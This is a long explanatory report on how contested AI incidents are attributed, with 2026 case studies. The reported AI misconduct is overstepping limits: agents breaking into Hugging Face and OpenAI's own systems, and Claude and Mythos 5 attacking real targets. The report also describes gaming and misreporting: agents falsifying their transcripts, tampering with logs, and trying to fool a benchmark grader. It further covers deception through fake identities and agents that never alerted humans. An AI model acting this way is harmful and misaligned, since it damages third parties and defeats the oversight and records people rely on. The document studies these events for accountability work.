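# Multi-party investigation of disputed AI incidents: can such bodies say who was responsible?

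## What it means to attribute an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, on some definitions, nearly causes it. The OECD limits the term to harm that has happened: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property or the environment. The public AI Incident Database also counts near misses, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Attributing an incident means establishing which system acted, who was running it and who is accountable for the result.

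An AI incident is contested when the parties dispute what happened, why, or who is responsible. The parties usually include the developer (the company that built and trained the model, often called a lab) and the deployer (the organisation or person that ran the system). Governments become involved when the harm crosses a border or when a state body was the deployer. A tripartite body would divide its seats among labs, states and deployers. No standing body of this kind appears to exist as of December 2026.

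### Four findings about one event

In an invented case, a developer in one country trains a model and sells access to it. A security firm in a second country uses the model to run an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, often without a person approving each step. The agent's job is to look for weak points in the networks of the firm's clients. It enters the computers of a port in a third country and deletes the files that schedule the cranes, which closes the port for four days. The third country's government accuses the firm of working for the second country's military. The firm blames the model, which went outside a written list of permitted networks. The developer answers that the firm had switched off a filter and given the agent passwords it did not need. The second country's government denies any involvement.

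Technical attribution is a finding on which system or model acted. Suppose the port's records trace the deletions to a server that the firm rents, and the style of the commands matches the developer's model. This evidence identifies the system but does not show that the firm started the agent, because an intruder with a stolen password could have done so from the same account. Operational attribution is a finding on who was running the system at the time, and it requires other evidence, such as login records, bills and the text of the task.

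Attributing responsibility means finding who ordered the act, permitted it or must answer for it. Even if evidence points to the firm's own staff, there are still several candidates. A ministry may have picked the target, a manager may have approved the passwords against advice, or the developer may have known of a defect and sold the model anyway. A finding of cause is separate. It explains why the event happened and need not blame anyone. For example, the list of permitted networks may have contained a typing error, or the agent may have read a web page on which a stranger had planted instructions (prompt injection).

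Under international law, a state can be found responsible before anyone knows the cause. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rule that the conduct of a state's own organ is the conduct of the state, whatever carried out the individual act. So if a military unit ran the agent, its government is responsible for what happened to the port, even if nobody ever learns why the agent left its list. If the military worked through a private firm, the port's government would have to prove "effective control", which is a demanding test. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that financing, organising and equipping a force, and even selecting its targets, did not meet it.

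*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) restates the Tripartite Attribution Framework, which also formally defines technical and operational attribution, for cyber operations that an AI system carries out for a state. Technical attribution covers which state's system acted. Operational attribution covers who deployed it, and requires a record that identifies the unit or commander who activated the system. The third level, command attribution, requires that the commander who authorised the deployment knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against their unlawful use. Malik, Nayak and colleagues write that "a finding at one level does not entail a finding at another". "Tripartite" refers to these three levels, not to seats on an investigating body. Command attribution is also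 narrower than attribution of responsibility, which includes companies and civilians.

They apply the levels to three operations. For Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, they grade the technical evidence as strong, but no public document shows who authorised its release. For NotPetya, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries in 2017, a US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers rested on reused code and shared infrastructure, but the decision to let the malware spread beyond Ukraine remains undocumented. Volt Typhoon, a long intrusion into American infrastructure that the US government attributes to China, left weak technical evidence and no public trace of a chain of command. These grades are their reading of the public record, and Stuxnet and NotPetya predate today's AI agents. Still, Nayak and colleagues, whose team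 shares four members with the first, found the same gap across eleven operations, with comparatively strong technical attribution but almost no legal consequence or compensation.

Earlier work on attributing cyber attacks also used levels. The Q-Model sorts evidence into technical, operational and strategic layers, and the rules in *An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) pass conclusions from each layer up to the next. Neither scheme has a separate place for cause. In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for recording what groups of AI agents do, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) separate what happened, what caused it and who is answerable, and say that each needs its own standard of evidence.

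### Why AI makes each finding harder

Investigators of ordinary cyber attacks often recognise a hacking group by its habits, such as the tools it prefers and the order in which it uses them. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that these habits will converge as attackers hand the work to AI agents. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that investigators would find fewer human mistakes, and that an attacker could tell an AI system to imitate another group's style. Some clues would remain, such as money trails, motives and the ownership of servers. But even a perfect match between the port attack and a particular model would identify only a product, which thousands of customers may have been running that weekend.

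The party with the account records is usually the one that can narrow down the source of an incident. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the AI platform Hugging Face stopped an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days later. Even good records may not show who was responsible. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a design that anchors logs in a blockchain so that later changes can be detected, but such a log still does not identify the responsible operator. An agent may act under a user's identity or its own, and it may pass work to agents that belong to other companies. Sardianos and colleagues report that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's permission back to the human who gave it.

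Establishing the cause is harder still. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts possible causes into three types. System factors are choices in training and design, such as feedback that rewarded the wrong behaviour. Contextual factors are conditions at the time of use, such as a vague task, excessive access or a planted instruction. Cognitive errors are visible failures in the agent's conduct, such as overlooking an input or misreading a request; the term does not imply a humanlike mind. All three could apply to the port case at once. To tell them apart, an investigator needs logs of all the model's inputs and outputs, including any written reasoning, as well as documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools.

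A public advisory seldom gives enough detail to establish why an AI incident happened. For example, the public could learn that EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, let a malicious email extract private data, but not how the assistant had processed the email or exactly why the defences had missed it. Full access does not guarantee an answer either. After an April 2025 update made one of its models excessively flattering, OpenAI could offer only the hypothesis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined badly.

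*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show how access affects what investigators can conclude. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and three parties investigate. The developer, which holds the model and its training data, links the behaviour to tampered training examples with high confidence. The firm has logs and prompts but not the model's internals, and reaches a medium-confidence finding about the path the failure took. The regulator sees only inputs and outputs. It can show that the behaviour was systematic, but not whether the fault lay in the model or in the information supplied to it, and it later learns that the developer has already updated the model. Nobody has yet tried the paper's procedure on a large set of real investigations, but the pattern is hard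 to dispute. It is a problem for any investigating body that includes the parties, because the member with the best evidence may also have the most to lose from it.

The records may also be incomplete. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. The EU AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts for *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), point out that six months may run out before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker introduced gradually. The Act also doesn't specify which fields to log for tool calls or for work that one agent delegates to another.

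Agents can also interfere with the record. Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs. Sardianos and colleagues assume that the suspects write the record. Cryptographic logging can show that nobody altered an entry but cannot by itself show that none is missing, so their design numbers the entries in each channel so that a missing one leaves a gap.

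Investigators can often repeat a test on a crashed machine or a failed part, but an AI agent may behave differently the second time. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. If every run independently carried that same chance, someone who repeated the test ten times would see no such action with a probability of (112/122)¹⁰, or about 43 per cent. A clean rerun is therefore weak evidence that the agent did not cause an incident. The rerun also has to copy the original conditions, which in AISI's test included open internet access and some disabled safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. For the port, that would mean using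 the same model version, tools, documents and settings, and the developer may have retired the model by then.

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a given agent, and it can fail when many agents take part. If any of three interchangeable agents could have deleted the port's files, removing one changes nothing, so none counts as a cause. Sardianos and colleagues propose comparing how much harm investigators would avert by removing all the agents together with how much they would avert by removing each alone. In this example, removing all three averts all of the harm, and removing any one averts none. Investigators would then attribute the harm to the combination and turn to whoever assembled it.

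Responsibility is also hard to establish, because the law often depends on what a person knew. Malik and colleagues cite the *Blaškić* judgment, in which the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that knowing of some risk, however low, is not enough to make a commander liable. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a broader test for military commanders, "should have known". Under either test, an agent that finishes its work in minutes may give nobody any warning. Companies face a similar gap in civil liability, because the developer, the deployer and the hosting firms each control only part of the system.

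Some disagreements would remain even with perfect evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that there may be no single truth about an incident that arises between people and agents. That seems too strong for technical attribution, since the files either came from the firm's server or did not, but it is more plausible for cause. Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. An engineer and a lawyer could both be right about the port while naming different causes.

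### How investigating bodies differ

Four kinds of body might take up the port case. An accident investigation looks for causes to prevent a repeat, and usually leaves blame and compensation to others. A fact-finding commission establishes disputed facts, often for states or an international organisation, and its report is not necessarily binding. A criminal inquiry looks for people to prosecute, and its evidence must eventually satisfy a court. In an arbitration, the parties agree to be bound by the decision of arbitrators, some of whom they typically choose. The case could go to all four, and their answers could differ without conflicting because each has a different job.

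Bodies of the same kind still vary a great deal, including in who appoints their members. Party-appointed members are chosen by one side in the dispute, while neutral members are those no disputing party chose alone. Who pays the members matters as much as who appoints them. Under the scheme in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a separate fund administrator selects, assigns and pays the outside evaluators of AI systems. Aviation goes further by keeping airlines, regulators and accident investigators in separate institutions. Where that separation is missing, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

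The decision rule determines how much a body's members can disagree and still reach a finding. Under a unanimity rule, every member must vote for a finding, so each party-appointed member holds a veto. Under consensus, the body adopts a finding without a vote if no member formally objects, so a doubtful member can stay silent. Under a majority rule, the body can reach a finding against a party's wishes, though the losing side may then reject it. How much a veto hinders the body depends on how party-appointed members vote.

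Attribution also depends on the standard of proof, the degree of certainty a body requires before it accepts a finding. Civil courts commonly require a fact to be more likely than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The deployer's medium-confidence finding in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example might meet the civil standard but would almost certainly fail the criminal one. If a body does not state its standard, each party may judge the findings by its own.

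Compulsory powers are legal authority to demand documents, testimony and access. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU AI Act and related law let authorities demand documentation and datasets, enter business premises, inspect without notice and, under certain conditions, obtain source code. But after an incident, the provider of an AI system investigates itself and has no specific duty to report the result. Compulsory powers are also limited by jurisdiction. The port's government could seize the port's servers, but it would need help from abroad to get access to the developer's.

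A party that can delay or redact the report can also change what the public learns, even if the findings stay the same. Finally, the mandate may or may not cover blame. Excluding it can make witnesses more willing to talk, but it also means the body will not name who was responsible. The verification scheme above takes a middle course by treating evaluators' findings as evidence and leaving verdicts to others.

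The outcome can differ from one level to the next, so that members agree on which model entered the port and split on whether a ministry ordered it. On any one question, there are six possibilities:

- Agreed attribution: all members join in a finding on who or what was responsible.
- Attribution with dissent: the body makes a finding, and one or more members record their disagreement.
- Divided report: the members sign one report but reach different conclusions on the main question, and the body as a whole has no answer.
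- Parallel reports: different parties or bodies publish separate accounts of the same event, with no joint conclusion.
- Inconclusive report: the members agree that the evidence does not support a finding.
- No report: the body never finishes, loses its mandate or cannot publish.

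## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: outside investigators on the developer's terms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had directed them to. OpenAI acknowledged within days that the agents were its own. It was both developer and deployer so, unlike in the port case, the blame did not have to be divided between two companies. The dispute since then has been over why the break-in happened and how far OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI holds most of the evidence on both points.

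Establishing even the undisputed facts required records from both companies. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to one of their own tests, and a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. According to OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face had also found the same account with the outside service, and an OpenAI hostname, in its own inquiry. The hostname alone could have meant that an intruder was misusing OpenAI's servers. That explanation was no longer plausible once the companies compared their findings,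 and OpenAI went public on 21 July.

OpenAI gave few details at first. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more, and that OpenAI had promised a review with external advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. One adviser, the security firm CrowdStrike, was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, an arrangement that can help a US company keep the work confidential. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to say that it was also working with two outside research groups.

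### Who investigated, and on what terms

The two groups were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep such models under control. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. By the definitions used here they were party-appointed, because OpenAI alone invited them. Neither Hugging Face nor any government had anyone on the team. METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

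On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how their written reasoning developed, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the benchmark, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, had contributed to the behaviour.

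The first six resembled questions in a proposal for independent investigations that METR had published the day before. According to The Decoder, METR also wanted outside researchers to look for root causes, try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it had emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was of the narrower kind. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation and remedies.

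OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an internal service that day, and 13 July because the attack on Hugging Face ended then. The investigators could not check when the model first gained access. The period left out unauthorised communication between agents in training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems, which went on until 19 July. In practice the team saw almost nothing from before 7 July, because OpenAI had deleted the agents' earlier messages when it rebuilt the affected service.

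The investigators had no power to compel anything. They could study the agents' logs only at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, The Indian Express reported. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers there and could ask for more data, but had no direct access to the company's systems. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

Finally, OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the scope and terms of the work, which it agreed at the outset to let the team describe. The team's private draft had more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some of the background on how the main model was trained. According to a statement on the first page, no unmarked redaction was important to the conclusions.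 The statement doesn't cover the other changes the investigators made after feedback from OpenAI, which included edits to emphasis and tone.

### Three visits and a changing draft

The original plan was for two days on site. On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each a log of the actions and written reasoning from one agent's run. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the improvised message board the agents had used to communicate. In their first draft, on 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were.

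Two days later the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the wider data that would settle the matter. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial extra time, and preferred to go ahead with the data they had and describe the gaps. It invited them back for 5 and 6 August. To measure the gaps, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI traced six of the same fifteen. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 attack messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

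OpenAI responded to the estimate by collecting a larger set and inviting the team back for 15 and 16 August, though it could have disputed the figure or published anyway. This time it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The earlier selection had relied on a list of signs of intrusion, which would tend to miss anything nobody had thought to list. When the team repeated its test on the combined set, it traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the data, though for six of them it could not find the exact action. The investigators put the coverage at "well over 95%" of the board's messages. That is slightly generous, since one miss in a sample of 100 is still compatible with a true figure of about 95 per cent, but coverage was much better than in the earlier set.

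The extra data changed the team's findings as well as its confidence in them. The team discovered only on its third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts; its first search for deception had missed this. It also learned that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in a project, was part of the names of two agents, one of which had assigned work to hundreds of others. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that the team understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

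A report written after the first visit would therefore have contained errors and left out the tampering. It was OpenAI's decision whether to let the investigators return. Their openness about the gaps probably helped, since refusing would have meant publishing alongside a report that described OpenAI's data as incomplete.

### What the three could attribute

The final report, published on 26 August, gives firm answers on technical attribution. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The other 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that ran without some of its usual safeguards in this test. The investigators wrote that these two models made up "the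 vast majority or all" of the agents, but could not exclude a small contribution from others. Within the window, nobody has disputed this attribution.

The percentages count agents and do not measure which model did the damage. OpenAI's own report attributes the main chain of compromise to the internal model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data into a public dataset.

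OpenAI's report also describes a third model, whose actions fell outside the window that the independent team examined. On 19 July, this model regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own services by using material that earlier agents had left behind. It comes from the same family as Astra, the model that OpenAI was preparing to release, although its later training was different. Someone who read only the independent report would not learn that a model related to Astra had been involved in the wider episode. The outside team's answer to "which models?" was accurate for the window but incomplete, entirely because of the limits OpenAI had set.

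OpenAI was easy to identify as the agents' operator, since it said it ran them, but attribution went no further than the company. The investigators recorded that OpenAI approved a restart of the tests on 7 July, after a security investigation had interrupted them, but their seven questions did not cover who gave the approval or what that person knew about the agents' earlier conduct.

### Incomplete and partly false records

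Resets of the agents' working environments had erased some of the evidence of what the agents did, and some transcripts appear to have been cut short. The investigators estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

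Agents had also falsified some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, they had made the log show a command or result that differed from the real one. Every case the team found was a small, obvious test. The team looked for subtler falsification and found none, but noted that successful tampering might leave no trace. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they meant to deceive the benchmark's automated grader. References to escaping human detection were rare and weak.

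The end date also made it harder to tell whether agents had altered the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had administrator access to the systems that held it, so they could have edited or deleted messages first. The investigators thought this unlikely, because agents had little reason to do it and earlier attempts had failed. But they could not check, because they had no transcripts from those last days. OpenAI had excluded the best evidence on this question when it put the intrusion into its own systems out of scope.

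Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and three people could not read more than a thousand of them in six days. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, in which the team found serious errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under study in their summaries. When an agent under study submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team had a second agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first reviewer had perhaps been too harsh, since the other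 agents on the message board had approved the change.

Wijk called the analysis "very credulous". The investigators did not see GPT-5.6 Sol lie to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand and argued that they could not have examined this much data in the time available without AI help. That seems right, but the time limit was one of OpenAI's terms. Using another developer's model would have removed the conflict of interest, though perhaps not the carelessness. Hugging Face had used such a model, the openly available GLM-5.2, to decode much of what the agents had sent, according to the timeline extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

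### Three accounts of one break-in

That timeline, which Hugging Face published on 29 July, is the victim's account. The company's staff recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, partly from logs they had left on a rented computer and partly from Hugging Face's own records. The timeline is strong evidence of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but it could not settle what anyone at OpenAI had noticed beforehand. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the timeline, so it was not wholly independent.

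OpenAI's technical report came out on the same day as the outside team's and covers the whole period from May to July, but in less depth. OpenAI drew on the team's work, but the team did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to test its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI's report was less technical than Hugging Face's account, contained no code, and omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. The outside team only partly filled that gap by describing the instructions, which told each agent to use one particular weakness in the target software and warned that other methods would fail.

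These were parallel reports, but all three agree that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They differ on smaller matters: the outside team wrote that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counted fourteen. The more important disagreement is over motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for the general public, describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The outside team told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. By its account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate.

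OpenAI's summary also discusses the grader at length, so the two accounts overlap, but they suggest different remedies. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents were after answers, but would do little if they were trying to fool an examiner. According to both accounts, the check that the agents were trying hard to defeat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. The agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

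It is still unclear why the attack faded when it did, even after the outside report. A large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, before OpenAI had detected the attack. The agents that stopped included every important coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. The investigators suspected that some outside process had shut them down, but they did not know which.

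### Misaligned models or a negligent company

OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. It names four patterns in the agents' behaviour: they cheated to raise their scores, kept going on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted one another's goals. The field's term for this is misalignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developer did not intend. Much in the transcripts supports this view. Agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on anyway. Of 533 agents already on the message board some hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. The team found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried. A few agents did refuse to take part.

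Others focus on the company's conduct. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Indian Express that AI companies often ignore established safety and security practice from other industries. Much of the best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI itself. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and cyber tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed, or did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*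 (2026) describes these events as a series of missed signals. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them should have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI had also left the evaluations unmonitored, although it already had a system that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. In retrospective tests, the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved the system after the incident and knew what it was looking for, so the result may overstate how well a system deployed in July would have worked. Even so, the company's figures suggest that ordinary precautions would have made a large difference. When it ran a model with the setup and instructions it uses for paying customers, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

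By the usual test of causation, both the models' conduct and the missing safeguards probably count as causes. The two explanations also overlap. OpenAI had trained the internal model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and it believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of the training in collaboration. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved as intended. When a model keeps trying to do a task that cannot be done, its behaviour is to a considerable extent the result of people's decisions, so even a finding of misalignment would leave the company responsible for it.

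The remaining dispute is over how much of the agents' behaviour would carry over to other settings. If the same models would behave like this under normal safeguards, the main problem is in the training; if not, it is in how OpenAI ran the test. The outside team could have helped to settle this, but its remit excluded whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training and whether the safeguards were adequate. The public has only OpenAI's answers to these questions. On individual responsibility, OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs.

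### Why METR accepted, and what its critics wanted

METR defended itself in an unusually frank footnote. The investigators wrote that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they did not want AI developers to conclude from their report that inviting outsiders in is a mistake. They acknowledged that this had influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive claims. They also praised OpenAI for bringing them in while its own inquiry was still under way and for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, calling this an excellent precedent.

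Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the outside inquiry had covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Khlaaf objected to the secrecy. Nuclear and aviation companies also care about their intellectual property, but investigators still get access to their systems.

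Khlaaf's comparison is fair, but those investigators usually have the law behind them, and METR did not. Refusing OpenAI's terms would most likely have meant no outside report, and the false transcript entries might never have become public. The stronger objection is to calling the result a precedent. The influence METR admits to seems to have done little harm to what the report covers, since much of it is embarrassing to OpenAI. OpenAI had a greater effect earlier, when it decided what the team would look at. An organisation that hopes to be invited again will find it hard to refuse such limits. OpenAI can also point to an independent investigation of the incident, though it kept the most awkward questions for itself. It has said it will use what it learned to support future investigations better.

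### The Claude incidents

The next test of this model of investigation involves Anthropic, the developer of Claude. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

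Anthropic's explanation changed twice in six weeks. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude's written reasoning had repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation, so the company concluded that the models had attacked real targets by mistake. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it was blaming a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

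Anthropic had changed its mind after experiments in which staff reran the models from points in the original transcripts and altered the evidence in front of them. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, carried on attacking when staff made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to classify them as coming from a real system. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but had assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often once staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training but could not identify a single one.

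The Hugging Face findings warrant caution because the outside team's account of why the agents acted relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, the same kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. Anthropic could test its models' reasoning by rerunning them, but the outside team could not do the same because OpenAI had locked away the main model.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, on better terms than OpenAI's. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two can agree to extend it. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In August, before the work had properly begun, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they found a batch that their first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. They then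 searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. METR will cover all four incidents, which do not include one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude.

If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December. In October it published a review of Anthropic's own assessment of its models, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR expected different terms in future.

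Two longer pieces followed on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this work was separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

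So a reviewer who depends on a company's consent can still publish a disagreement with it, but others may not be able to check the reviewer's reasoning. For the companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it did so.

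## When the state ran the system: the UK AI Security Institute's tests and the Minab school strike

OpenAI could set the terms of METR's investigation because it held most of the evidence. In two other incidents in 2026, a government was in that position. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI models' hacking ability when one of them, Claude Mythos 5, acted against real people who had no part in the test. On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. US forces were using AI-enabled software to help with targeting. AISI published an incident report a week after discovering the problem, but the Pentagon had released no findings almost nine months after the strike.

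### What the institute found in its own tests

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the large labs, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In the July exercise, it ran seven models on two simulated networks to compare the networks. Each agent had to retrieve protected data. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed by the permitted routes and then wrongly concluded that a public software project was connected to its target. It submitted malicious code to the project and used false identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

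AISI's staff discovered this on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving a test machine. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

Technical and operational attribution were easy, since AISI had started every run and had the logs. Its staff catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company appears to have disputed the count, but OpenAI and AISI differed slightly in their wording. *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* (Gökmen, 2026) reported that OpenAI described its model's two actions as leaving the test environment and doing things beyond the exercise. AISI had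 given the agents internet access, so they did not need to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment around the test, and AISI wrote that none had tried to.

### Was it the model or the test?

The parties' first statements were both accurate, but each drew attention to the other side's share of responsibility. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told The Indian Express that two leading models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions they had not been asked to take", and that AISI had caught and stopped them quickly. Anthropic stressed that the tests had run under "deliberately permissive conditions", without safeguards and with unrestricted internet access.

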